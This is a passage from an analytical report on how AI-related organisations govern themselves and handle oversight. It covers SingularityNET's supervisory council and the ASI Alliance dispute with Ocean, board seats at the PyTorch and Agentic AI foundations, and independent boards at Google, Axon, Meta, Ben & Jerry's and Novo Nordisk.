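The three projects approved the deal differently, according to lawyers at Mayer Brown. Fetch.ai's token holders voted three times, once on merging the token and once on each of the two partners. SingularityNET's vote required a supermajority, and Ocean held no token vote.

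In *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), Fetch.ai announced on 16 April that both votes had passed. The announcement gave the exchange rates, including 0.433350 of a new token for each SingularityNET token, but not the turnout or the number of votes on each side. Readers could not tell from it whether thousands of people or a few large holders had approved the deal.

SingularityNET's Foundation negotiated the alliance deal in private, announced it and then called the vote. It also helped draft the alliance's constitution, which voters would see only after the result. The council objected publicly. Its members feared that the alliance would concentrate power, which they saw as a threat to safe and ethical development.

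The Foundation had some reason for secrecy, because news of merger talks moves token prices and, as the Blueprint acknowledges, consulting the community during such talks may be impractical. But this doesn't explain why the constitution had to wait until after the vote, because the deal was already public when the vote was held.

The council also noticed that Foundation employees did not publicly contradict the Foundation's position during the vote. That is normal in a company, but the Blueprint expresses doubt that it should be normal in a decentralised organisation. Council members also worried about how dissent would affect their own chances of future positions in the project. An elected overseer who hopes to work for the organisation later has a reason to keep quiet, just as an appointed one does.

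The Blueprint poses the general problem as the question "how much do you like democracy when the public disagrees with you". The merger is only a partial example, because the voters agreed with the Foundation and disagreed with the council they had elected. Token holders may have looked at the deal and liked it, and they may also have given the council little thought since October.

### How the council ended

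The council's mandate expired on 31 May 2024, and it had no procedure for handing over its work. Its Blueprint, more than 90 pages long, reviewed the project function by function. It found no ethics or safety oversight of the Foundation's AGI decisions, grants or spin-off companies. It also criticized the Foundation for spending growing sums on development and almost nothing on safety.

They proposed a sensible test of improvement, which was whether independent checks had stopped at least one Foundation initiative for ethical or safety reasons. Their early recommendations were more modest, and included ethics training for at least half of all paid staff within 18 months and a professionally facilitated assembly where different groups would agree on priorities.

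The council also proposed a successor with four members and real control of its wallet. Any three of five keyholders could approve a payment, but the fifth keyholder, a Foundation employee, would sign only in an emergency. Two members would serve two years and two would serve one, so half the seats would come up for election each year. Members would earn at least $1,000 a day for at least two days a week, or a minimum of about $104,000 a year.

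Two of these changes would have addressed weaknesses of the first council, which depended on the Foundation for money and lasted barely long enough to learn its job. However, the proposal kept the previous election process, which the Foundation organised.

In September 2024 the Foundation published a closing statement, summarised in *SingularityNET (AGIX) Releases Final Supervisory Council Progress Update* (Jengar, 2024). In it, the Foundation thanked the council, mentioned disagreements on several points and promised to take time to absorb the findings. Jengar's summary gives no date for electing a successor. The council's term had ended and a new council needed the Foundation to call an election, so oversight could lapse without the Foundation dismissing or overruling the council.

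### A council of founders

The new alliance had its own governing council. Its proposed first members were Humayun Sheikh, who founded Fetch.ai, as chairman; Goertzel as chief executive; and Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy, two of Ocean's founders. Each seat in effect belonged to one of the partner organisations. Software foundations with company members also use this arrangement. The Blueprint later described two representatives for each organisation.

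Adding a partner, issuing more tokens or changing the council's constitution needed approval from two thirds of the council and then a majority of token-weighted votes. Two of the three organisations voting together could reach two thirds of the six-member council. But each foundation also had a veto, because decisions became binding only after all three had ratified them separately. Mayer Brown's lawyers pointed out that nobody had explained how ratification would work once the three separate tokens had disappeared.

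The lawyers also warned that the council's members had no fiduciary duties to token holders, meaning they were not legally required to act in token holders' interests the way company directors must for shareholders. In many DAOs, a few people hold the keys to the main wallet and often have no such duty to carry out token holders' decisions, so even a formally decisive vote can depend on their goodwill.

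On 9 October 2025, Ocean's foundation withdrew its directors and sent notice that it was resigning from the alliance with immediate effect. Ocean had joined without a token vote. The Block reported in *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* that Ocean wanted independent funding and control over its own token. According to Ocean's account, as relayed by Forkast, it left because of pressure from Fetch.ai over converting tokens. The alliance's first reply was mild, saying that "transitions are natural".

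ASI Alliance's board soon accused Ocean of an apparent breach of contract in its *Statement from the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, and suspended the "bridge", the software that exchanged Ocean's tokens for the merged ones. Holders had already converted about 81% of Ocean's tokens. The owners of the rest, some 270 million tokens at 37,334 addresses, had not chosen to leave the alliance, but they could no longer convert their tokens while the directors decided what to do.

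The board also asked its lawyers whether the alliance's community could vote on what to do with 110 million merged tokens that had not yet gone to Ocean's holders, including whether to destroy them. The remaining Ocean tokens would have converted into about 117 million merged tokens at the fixed exchange rate, so the 110 million were roughly what had been set aside for their owners. Destroying them would have benefited the voters by making their own tokens scarcer. Most of the loss would have fallen on Ocean holders, who could vote only if they also owned the merged token, so a token vote would have been a poor way to settle the question fairly.

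### Whose tokens were they?

The dispute then moved to the "community" tokens that Ocean had set aside. On 4 November 2025 Fetch.ai and three token holders sued Ocean's foundation, its founders and related bodies in federal court in New York. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*, the plaintiffs say Ocean had promised about 700 million tokens as rewards for contributors, under a DAO it called fully decentralised and autonomous. They allege that in June 2025 Ocean moved the DAO's assets to a new company in the Cayman Islands, converted 661 million tokens into 286 million merged tokens, and sold about 263 million of those. That would be more than a tenth of the merged tokens in circulation.

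Ocean's lawyer called the case a "very strange lawsuit" aimed at social media and said Ocean would contest it vigorously. In February 2026 the founders and an associated organisation argued that the New York court had no jurisdiction over defendants based in Romania and Germany or over the decentralised organisation, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*. The allegations are unproven.

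Bubblemaps, a firm that traces cryptocurrency transfers, independently found conversions of the same size, and by 14 October nearly 270 million merged tokens had gone to the exchange Binance or to a private trading firm, according to Unchained. The public ledger shows where tokens went, but not whether the people who moved them had promised not to, or who had the authority to approve the move.

In *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, the ASI Alliance proposed that neutral contributors review those questions and that token holders regain control over any remaining community funds. The proposal was reasonable, though the alliance was a party to the dispute. The episode also casts doubt on the 2024 merger votes, because the plaintiffs say the promise about community tokens was central to the approval. If they are right, voters relied on a promise they had no practical way to enforce.

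### Bittensor's senate

Bittensor is a network that pays participants in its own token for supplying AI services. In its original governance design, three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which the founders set up, could propose changes to the network, and a senate approved or rejected each proposal by majority vote. The senate was made up of the largest validators, the participants who score other people's work, ranked by how many tokens they and their supporters had committed to them.

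The senate could block proposals but could not make them, so a reform that the founders disliked would never reach a vote. SingularityNET's council, by contrast, could suggest anything but had no power to block. Senate members also had regular earnings from the network, which gave them a strong reason to reject changes that cut those earnings and less reason to reject profitable changes that put the public at risk.

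Small holders had a useful power in this design because they could move their tokens to another validator at any time, without waiting for an election. A senator who lost enough support would lose the seat. In practice, a small holder is likely to choose the validator that pays best, so the same decision is both an investment and a vote.

### Do token holders make good overseers?

The main argument for token elections is that token holders lose money when a project's leaders waste funds or break promises, because the token's price falls. This gives them a financial reason, which the public lacks, to monitor the leaders. The lawsuit against Ocean is some evidence for this, since three of the plaintiffs are ordinary token holders.

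Token holders lose money when the token's price falls, but an unsafe AI system could harm people who own no tokens. The price may well rise when a project rushes out a risky product. For this reason, Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to hold the company's stock, and the independent directors of OpenAI's old board had no equity. SingularityNET's council similarly doubted that there was enough room for dissent about the dangers of AGI, given the financial incentives to press ahead. Token holders can also sell within minutes, which is usually easier than reading a long proposal and trying to improve it.

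Supporters also point out that anyone can inspect and recount votes on a public ledger. Arbitrum's rule on bought votes would be hard to apply without such records. This openness is an advantage over Anthropic's trust, whose members deliberate in private, but it helps much less when a foundation doesn't explain its count, as at SingularityNET. Public votes also let vote buyers check that sellers voted as agreed, which is one reason political elections use secret ballots.

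Grace Rachmany, who wrote much of the Blueprint, thought the experience showed that democracy could work. Token holders had elected three people from different continents who produced a competent report despite their disagreements, and she credited the Foundation with paying for it. Her defence of the people the voters chose is fair. They lacked power because of the Foundation's rules, and a better electorate would not have changed that.

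The Blueprint supports moving from elections in which only token holders vote to ones that represent several kinds of stakeholder. SingularityNET already had a small example in its Ambassador Program, in which volunteers earn a say by doing work, whether or not they own tokens. They choose their own budgets, and the council admired their procedures for handling disagreement. However, they have no vote in the Foundation's decisions and do not control their own wallet. Their budget is also limited, so each new member leaves less money for the existing ones, who therefore have a financial reason to keep the electorate small.

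## How do AI foundations with member organisations fill their boards?

In a membership foundation, the size of a company's annual fee decides whether it gets its own board seat, a share of one, or none, whereas a company that wants influence over a token project can buy tokens. Membership foundations look after software and standards that competing companies all depend on and that none of them wants a rival to own. They do not control an AI company, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, which has no such members.

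### Buying a seat at PyTorch

PyTorch is free software for building and training AI models. Researchers at what is now Meta began it in 2016, and in September 2022 the company handed it to a new PyTorch Foundation, a fund inside the Linux Foundation. The current rules for board seats are in a charter attached to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement* and last amended in January 2026.

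| Tier | Annual fee | Board seats | Who picks the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, for at least two years | One each | The member company |
| Gold | $150,000 | One for every three members | The board, from the members' nominees |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | One for every ten members, up to three | The board, from the members' nominees |
| Associate (nonprofits) | None | One at most, if the board wants it | The board, from the members' nominees |
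| Technical Advisory Council | None | One, for its chair | The council |

Each Gold and Silver member can nominate one employee for the board, but the sitting board, not the members, chooses who gets a seat. As long as Platinum companies hold most of the seats, they decide who represents the smaller companies. The board can also reject the nonprofits' nominee at any time, even after nominations close.

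Each representative has one vote, but Gold members pay more per vote than Platinum members. Three Gold members together pay $450,000 for one seat, while a Platinum member pays $350,000 and chooses its own representative. Very small companies pay the least per vote, since ten of them can get a Silver seat for $50,000 in total, but the charter allows only three Silver seats.

The rest of the board could in theory outvote the Platinum members. If there were 12 Platinum members, the others would need 13 votes. Three Silver representatives, one nonprofit representative and the technical council's chair would provide five, and the other eight would have to come from Gold seats, which would take 24 Gold members. The charter is unclear about whether the chair can vote, and without that vote they would need 27 Gold members. Even then, the board would have picked every Gold, Silver and nonprofit representative,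 probably while Platinum members still had the majority.

Blocking a charter change is more realistic, because a change needs two thirds of the entire board. Two Gold seats would bring the non-Platinum votes to seven, leaving the 12 Platinum members one vote short of the 13 needed to pass a change. Under the previous charter, published by the PyTorch Foundation (2025), ordinary paying members below the top tier shared at most three seats, so they could not have outvoted even the six founding companies.

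The board also needs the Linux Foundation's approval to amend the rules. The Linux Foundation holds the money and has final authority over how the fund spends it.

### Meta gave up control by the calendar

Meta did not hand over PyTorch all at once. For the first year its votes equalled 1.2 times everyone else's combined. The founding board had five other companies, so Meta had six votes to their five and could win any ordinary vote alone. A later stage cut the multiple to 0.8, which would have given Meta four votes against five. It then needed one ally to win, but could still stop any change to the charter. Since 14 September 2025 Meta's representative has had one vote, like everyone else. (Read literally, the charter has no special rule for the year from September 2023, probably because of a drafting mistake.)

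When it launched the foundation, Meta AI promised that a diverse group would make decisions "in a transparent and open manner". That description was generous, because the board met in private and Meta had a majority on it. But Meta's extra votes had an end date, so nobody had to persuade the company to give them up, whereas the special share of Anthropic's founders has no end date.

### Who decides about the code?

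The PyTorch board controls the budget, marketing and brand, but a member cannot get a feature added to the software by paying for a board seat. The charter bars the board from managing the technical work, which includes setting the rules for contributions, changing the software's licence and choosing maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into the code.

Four fifths of the board can vote to remove or replace PyTorch's lead maintainer. On a board of 19 that would take 16 votes, so any four members could block it. This makes removal over one disputed feature unlikely, but a maintainer who annoyed nearly every sponsor could still be removed.

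The Technical Advisory Council sits between the board and the maintainers. Each Platinum company appoints one member, and so does each project with a vote on the council. Gold members get one seat for every three companies and, unlike on the board, choose these representatives themselves. The council has little power to give orders, but it coordinates the projects, recommends where money should go and votes on giving further projects a seat, which requires a two-thirds vote of the council and the board's approval.

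The division between sponsors and programmers is also less sharp in practice than on paper, because companies employ people on both sides. Andrew Wafaa of the chip designer Arm, for example, sits on both the board and the technical council, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *Governing Board* page. Programmers who lose an argument can copy the code and continue elsewhere, since the licence is open, but they would have to use another name because the Linux Foundation or its affiliate holds the trademark.

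### Eight companies, two committees

The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 9 December 2025 to look after three projects for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose.

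The Agentic AI Foundation announced at its launch that its Platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The tier is limited to eight members, so it was full from the start and newcomers cannot buy a seat. PyTorch's charter has no such limit.

Zhong Wu of Shopify took the Gold members' shared seat in January 2026. The Stack reported 18 Gold members at launch, and the foundation has since announced 18, 4, 3 and 7 more. If none has left, 50 companies now share Wu's seat. At list prices, they pay $10 million a year in total, while the eight Platinum members pay $2.8 million. Under PyTorch's formula, 50 Gold members would have 16 seats, twice the number of Platinum companies.

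At the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), the lower tiers cannot outvote the top one. If every representative has one vote, Wu's vote can change the result only when the Platinum companies split four to four or some are absent. A 2026 list of the *Governing Board*, for example, includes nobody from Block. The foundation's roughly 250 other members are smaller companies, universities, nonprofits and government bodies, and their benefits do not include a board seat.

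Many open-source foundations leave technical questions to a committee of contributors. The board of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) instead appointed a technical committee with one person from each Platinum company (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). David Nalley, who works for Amazon Web Services, chairs the board, and an Anthropic employee chairs the committee. Under the foundation's rules, a new project needs votes from more than half of the committee's eight members, then final approval from the board. The same eight companies therefore vote on each application twice, through different employees, while the Gold members' representative votes only on the board.

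The committee does not run the projects it admits. MCP's maintainers, for instance, are working on a security problem that lets attackers trick users into granting access, because programs can connect without first registering with each other. These maintainers are a small group of programmers whom no member elected, and how they fix the problem affects the safety of many agents.

### The argument over company influence

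Criticism of the Agentic AI Foundation began the day after its launch, when Melvin Carvalho wrote on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C that it looked like "a pay for access model". *Agentic AI Foundation* (Cornejo, 2025) quotes his message in full. The criticism was easy to make because the first version of the foundation's *Members* page offered Platinum companies "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". The foundation now offers them "direct input" instead, but their guaranteed seats have not changed.

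The Linux Foundation told The Stack that "no single member can steer things unilaterally" and that project maintainers and steering committees make the technical decisions. That is true, and it offers some protection when the members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would all want to stop one another from taking control. But it only protects against a takeover by one company. The eight also have interests in common, such as keeping out a start-up whose standard would replace theirs, and competition among them does not stop them from acting together on those interests.

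Asimov's Addendum's *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* opens with a different worry, taken from a TechCrunch report, that one company's version of a standard could become the default because it ships fastest or has the most users. Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, replied in the same report that dominance in open source "emerges from merit and not vendor control". There are good precedents for his view, including Kubernetes, which became the dominant software for running applications across many machines. Still, a company with a hugely popular chatbot can spread its own version of a standard without any board votes, even if its only advantage is distribution.

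Nalley's best evidence for neutral governance is MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and he credits the AAIF for their collaboration. But the extension came out on 26 January 2026, seven weeks after the AAIF launched, so much of the work probably began before the foundation existed.

Pineda (2026) wrote in *A Stronger Voice*, a post on the foundation's blog, that smaller members had expertise to offer but that the route to contributing "stayed foggy". The foundation responded by giving members more ways to take part, but no additional vote on the board. They can publish on its blog, attend office hours with its leaders and chair working groups, which only Platinum and Gold members had chaired in February.

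### Letting in younger projects

The AAIF's best-documented strategic decision came in 2026, when its board and technical committee relaxed the requirements for admitting projects. Until then, a project had to be in wide use. Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer and former head of open source at Block, argued in *Catch Them Early* (2026) that the old rule admitted only projects that had already succeeded.

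A project can enter the new "Sandbox" stage if it has working code, a named maintainer, and either some outside interest or a convincing reason to exist. It gets a neutral home but no funding or marketing. To move up, it needs two unrelated organisations seriously using it, code from at least two organisations over six months, and a growth plan that a sponsor on the technical committee accepts. If it has not applied to move up within a year, the committee discusses shelving it.

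Requiring two organisations is a sensible guard against projects that are really one company's product. The sponsor requirement is more awkward, because every committee member works for a Platinum company, so a project that threatens all eight needs a sponsor from one of its competitors. Surtani said some of the rules were judgement calls, asked for public criticism and promised yearly counts of projects accepted, promoted and shelved. Those counts would be more useful if they also showed which projects came from Platinum companies.

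The AAIF records its technical committee's meetings and lets anyone watch, and PyTorch's technical council also meets in public. Nalley mentions no such access to the AAIF board, which has the final say on projects. PyTorch's board meets in private unless a majority decides otherwise, and it can act by written consent without meeting. Outsiders cannot tell how often Meta used its extra votes, or whether the smaller members' representatives have ever opposed the Platinum companies.

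### Seats for critics at the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI tried to put companies and their critics on the same board. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in 2016 as a nonprofit that would study AI and develop good practice, and promised equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors. Nonprofit groups did not have to contribute as much money as a technology company to be represented. With half of the votes, non-corporate directors can block a proposal if they vote together, but they need at least one corporate director's vote to pass their own.

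The Partnership on AI's board governs only the partnership and cannot tell members such as Amazon or Google what to build. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned in October 2020 for roughly this reason. It had joined hoping to change how companies behave, but had not found that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically, and it saw a shrinking role for groups like itself. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which a body half run by technology companies was never likely to demand.

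Most of the other nonprofit members stayed, so the resignation does not prove that the partnership was useless to them. It does show how little a dissatisfied nonprofit can do there. Unlike a company, it has no funding to withdraw, so leaving can only take away some of the partnership's credibility, and only if people notice.

### One member, one vote at LAION

LAION, which publishes free datasets for training AI, is a registered association under German law, and its members elect its board. Under the German Civil Code's default rules, members can dismiss the board at any time, a tenth of them can force a meeting, and changing the statutes takes three quarters of the votes cast. An association can alter many of these rules in its own statutes, but by default its members have equal votes, whereas PyTorch and the AAIF base members' representation on the fees they pay.

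The weak point of member-elected boards is admission, because whoever decides who may join also decides who may vote. Equal votes among members also give no say to people outside the organisation. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, a list of billions of links to captioned images, included links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024. The children in those images had the strongest interest in how LAION checked its data, but no membership rule would have given them a vote.

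## How have independent boards at other companies fared in disputes with management?

A company without voting members can invite outsiders to criticise it, and it usually picks the outsiders itself. Google did this for AI, Axon for police technology and Meta for social media. Two other companies gave outsiders legal power. The independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's were responsible for its social mission, and a foundation holds most of the votes at the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. All five arrangements have come under strain, several in public, so there is more evidence about these conflicts than about most councils in AI companies.

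### A week at Google and three years at Axon

Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council after a week in 2019. The council had eight members, who were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. Staff petitioned against one member, Kay Coles James, who ran the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Schuett and colleagues recount that Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, announced his resignation on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council.

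The council never gave any advice, so nobody knows whether Google would have followed it. The dispute was entirely about who sat on the council. Google's staff had no part in choosing the members and could protest only after the company had published the names.

Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board lasted three years. Its 11 members held two official meetings a year, kept in touch with the company in between and published two annual reports. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended.

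In June 2022 Axon announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers for use in schools. It had not consulted the board, and nine of the 11 members resigned publicly. Axon put the project on hold at about the same time. The resignations probably contributed to that, but many people with no connection to the board had also criticized the plan.

Even if the resignations worked, they ended the board's influence, because members can resign only once. Later that year Axon set up an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, with 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain. The council is larger than the board it replaced, but its job looks narrower because it gives feedback on a limited number of products.

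### What Meta's Oversight Board can decide

Meta put more distance between itself and its Oversight Board. It pays into an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back. The trust funds a separate company, which contracts with the board's members. Meta appoints the trustees, who formally appoint the members, but it does not employ the members or pay them directly. Members work part-time, reportedly for six-figure sums, and serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice.

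One Board committee picks new members and recommends whether to renew or remove existing ones, and another sets the criteria for choosing cases. Members decide a case by a majority of those present, and nobody may abstain.

The Board's decisions on individual posts are binding, and Meta has agreed to restore a post to Facebook if the Board decides it should. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, and Meta can ask it for an advisory opinion on a policy, but Meta promises only to consider this advice and respond publicly.

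Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) counts more than 200 Oversight Board cases since 2020. That is a tiny fraction of the posts Meta removes or leaves up, so the Board's wider influence depends on its recommendations. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* counts 326 recommendations Meta had answered by the end of 2025. Meta has implemented about 75% of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

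Three quarters is a high rate for advice that a company is free to ignore, but the figure counts a request for a clearer notice to users the same as a request to change a rule that affects millions of people. Companies more readily accept recommendations that are easy to carry out, and a board that wants to be useful may learn to make them.

### The decision that went around the Board

In January 2025 Meta scrapped its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts. This was one of the largest changes to Meta's content policy since the Board began work. Meta could have asked the Board for an advisory opinion beforehand, but there is no public evidence that it consulted the Board.

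In an April 2025 ruling, the Board criticised Meta for having made its content policy changes hastily. Improve the News' *Meta's Oversight Board Voices Concern Over Content Policy Changes* summarises the ruling and the arguments on each side. Meta did not reverse the policy.

Later that year the Board accepted a request for an opinion on expanding Community Notes outside the United States. It published its opinion in March 2026, 14 months after the American decision. MLex's *Meta warned that community notes may fall short in tackling misinformation* (2026) reports that the Board thought the notes might not work as the main tool against misinformation. The Board wanted conditions on their use worldwide, especially during elections and conflicts, but did not judge the end of fact-checking in the United States.

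The Board could rule on a single disputed post within weeks or months, but it had no power over the decision that shaped how Meta would treat millions of posts. An opinion on the worldwide expansion is still valuable because Meta can act on it before expanding.

Dependence on company funding is another weakness. In 2024 Meta promised its Oversight Board at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). But in 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the funding significantly, signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might stop paying after that. Staff expected another round of layoffs. One option under discussion was for the board's trust to create a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

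On 28 May the Board's co-chair, Carozza, announced that Meta had committed enough money to keep the Board running through 2028. Carozza added in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would continue to refer difficult cases and respond to the Board's recommendations. MediaPost reported that the sum was $13 million, less than half a year's funding at the earlier rate, though the trust may still hold money from previous payments.

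Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta cannot cancel the Board's budget this year over an awkward ruling. It can decline to add more money, though, and the members know when the current funds will run out. There is no evidence that this has softened their rulings, and they criticised Community Notes while the funding was in doubt. Still, the Board is less independent than its legal structure implies, because Meta decides every few years whether it should continue.

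### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues break the design of an AI ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal form, members, decision-making process, and resources. The three boards differed on nearly all of them.

| Choice | Google's council | Axon's board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advice on AI | Advice on AI and police technology | Rulings on posts, advice on policy |
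| Legal form | Panel set up by the company | Panel set up by the company | Separate company funded by a trust |
| Members | 8, chosen by Google | 11, the first chosen by Axon's directors | 22 in 2023, the first chosen with the help of a formation committee |
| Decisions | Advisory | Advisory | Binding on posts, advisory on policy |
| Time and money | Four meetings a year planned | Two official meetings a year, about $15,000 each | Part-time work, reported six-figure pay, own staff |

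Schuett and colleagues list six possible jobs for a board at an AI company: advising the directors, overseeing the release of models and research, helping to assess risks, reviewing how the company manages risk in general, interpreting its ethical principles, and giving whistleblowers someone to contact. Each is hard to do without a right to hear about plans in time. Axon's board met and published reports, but it had no effective right to see the school drone plan before the public did. A clause requiring 30 days' notice of new weapons would have helped it more than extra meetings.

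Google's failure had to do with its members. Schuett and colleagues argue that whoever appoints a board's first members needs enough time and expertise, which often calls for a separate formation committee. They also warn that highly controversial appointees can put off other candidates and damage a board's credibility. A formation committee might have spotted the problem at Google, particularly if it had included employees, but it could also have chosen uncontroversial people who were unlikely to disagree with anyone.

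A board's legal form determines how easily the company can close it. Google needed only to change its mind, while Meta would have to break a contract or wait for the trust's money to run out. But members of external boards know less about the company than members of internal committees do. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key role in deciding how to release AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee regularly invites engineers to its working groups. Members of internal committees are employees, though, so they have more to lose from a serious disagreement.

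A board that needs a very large majority or high attendance to act will tend to do nothing, and one that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency. None of the three boards seems to have failed because of such rules. Google's never reached a vote, and nine of Axon's 11 members agreed.

Pay affects how much work board members can do. Someone paid $15,000 a year for two meetings cannot study a company's products closely, while Meta's better-paid members can spend much more time on a case. Higher pay also gives members more reason to want the board to survive.

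These choices explain a good deal, but the framework is based on reasoning about options and a handful of examples, not on tests of which designs reduce harm. A simpler explanation for the survival of Meta's board is that losing a dispute over one post barely affects the company. Meta gave the Board binding power over minor decisions and kept the major ones for itself. An AI company could copy the trust, the formation committee and the salaries and still get a weak board if the board's binding power covered individual chatbot answers but not the release of new models.

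### Ben & Jerry's

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, an unusual merger agreement let the brand keep an independent board and continue the social campaigning and charitable work that dated from its founding in 1978. Because the agreement was a contract, the independent directors, unlike Axon's advisers, seemed to have a promise they could enforce in court.

The arrangement began to break down in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever then sold the brand's rights in Israel. The independent board sued Unilever in 2022 for breaching the agreement, and they settled late that year. Fortune (2024) reports that the settlement left the Israeli business as a separate entity, and that Unilever agreed to pay $5 million in two instalments to human rights and humanitarian organisations chosen by the board's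 chair, Anuradha Mittal. The board's decision to stop sales in the West Bank was not carried out.

In November 2024 the Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever again, accusing it of censoring the brand's statements, including protests against the war in Gaza, and of blocking donations to Jewish Voice for Peace and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. The board later said Unilever had also tried to suppress criticism of President Trump and had ousted Dave Stever, the brand's chief executive, for supporting its activism. Unilever denied censorship and said Stever had resigned voluntarily.

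Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake. Within weeks, new rules barred anyone from serving on the Ben & Jerry's board for more than nine years. The limit counted years already served, so it removed Mittal, chair since 2018, and two other directors. Magnum said it wanted to "align principles and policies" across the business, according to FoodBev's *Ben & Jerry’s board pushes back against Magnum’s removal of chair*.

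VCPost's *Ben & Jerry's Board Reduced to Two Directors After Magnum's Misconduct Allegations* (2026) reports that Magnum also accused Mittal personally of serious misconduct. It cited an Ernst & Young audit of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity funded by the brand, that raised concerns about conflicts of interest. Mittal denies wrongdoing. In March 2026 she sued Unilever and Magnum for defamation, saying they had vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. The Jerusalem Post reports that Magnum called her claims unfounded.

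British governance guidance has long treated nine years as a point at which a director's independence becomes doubtful, so a nine-year limit is not unusual in itself. But Magnum had two reasons for removing the same person, and a general term limit let it do so without proving the misconduct. The limit also removed two directors who faced no such accusations.

The remaining independent directors tried to appoint a new member named Miller. Magnum said the appointment was invalid because they had not followed a nomination process that included checking Miller's eligibility and acceptance of the company's code of principles. Tiger Brokers' *Ben & Jerry's Board Members Say Magnum Blocked Appointment of New Director* gives both accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by late January 2026.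 The two who remained were the brand's chief executive and a director appointed by Unilever.

Mittal disputed Magnum's reasoning in a post quoted in BakeryAndSnacks' *Unilever faces defamation suit from former Ben & Jerry’s chair* (2026). She wrote that the merger agreement had created the independent board to make the mission last, so nobody could protect the mission by replacing the board. She is right about the board's purpose, but that does not mean its members should choose their own successors forever or be exempt from audits. The problem is that Magnum wrote the new rules on who could serve on a board meant to check Magnum's conduct.

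On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the board's lawsuit and part of an eighth. According to Stempel in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, the judge's main reason was that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement did not let the independent directors or the Ben & Jerry's Foundation sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. The claims that survived in full concern $4.5 million in payments that Unilever allegedly missed.

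The judge ruled that the plaintiffs could not bring most of their claims, but he did not find that Magnum had treated the board fairly. He allowed the directors to challenge the new eligibility rules. That challenge may matter more than the money because the rules include the term limit.

The independent directors had a contract that included a mission, but they had no clear right to enforce the parts that protected their own seats. The main ruling also came 21 months after they sued, when Magnum had already been running the brand without them for seven months. Anthropic's trust is better placed in this respect because it can elect directors without going to court.

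### How a foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation did not need a court either, because it holds 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk. The foundation, a nonprofit that funds science and humanitarian work, owns about 28% of the company's share capital through an investment company. Its A shares carry ten times as many votes as the B shares that the public buys.

Novo Nordisk had become Europe's most valuable company thanks to its weight-loss drug, Wegovy. Then sales growth slowed, its American rival Eli Lilly gained ground and the share price fell about two thirds from its 2024 peak. In May 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation pushed for the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, to leave early. Mike Doustdar replaced him and announced plans to cut 9,000 jobs.

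The Foundation and the board supported Doustdar and his plans but disagreed over how much to change the board. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 21 October that the directors had proposed adding a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the Foundation wanted a much larger change. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the Foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, told investors that the old board had been too slow to recognise what was happening in the American market. He described the disagreement as "a matter of urgency and a matter of scope", according to BioSpace.

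The directors could not win a vote and did not try to. They called a shareholders' meeting, and seven independent directors, including the chair, Helge Lund, and the vice chair, said they would not stand again. On 14 November, 24 days after the announcement, shareholders elected Sørensen as chair along with three other new directors. Four directors elected by employees kept their seats, as did one connected to the Foundation. The board shrank from 12 people to nine, which raised the employees' share of seats from a third to four ninths.

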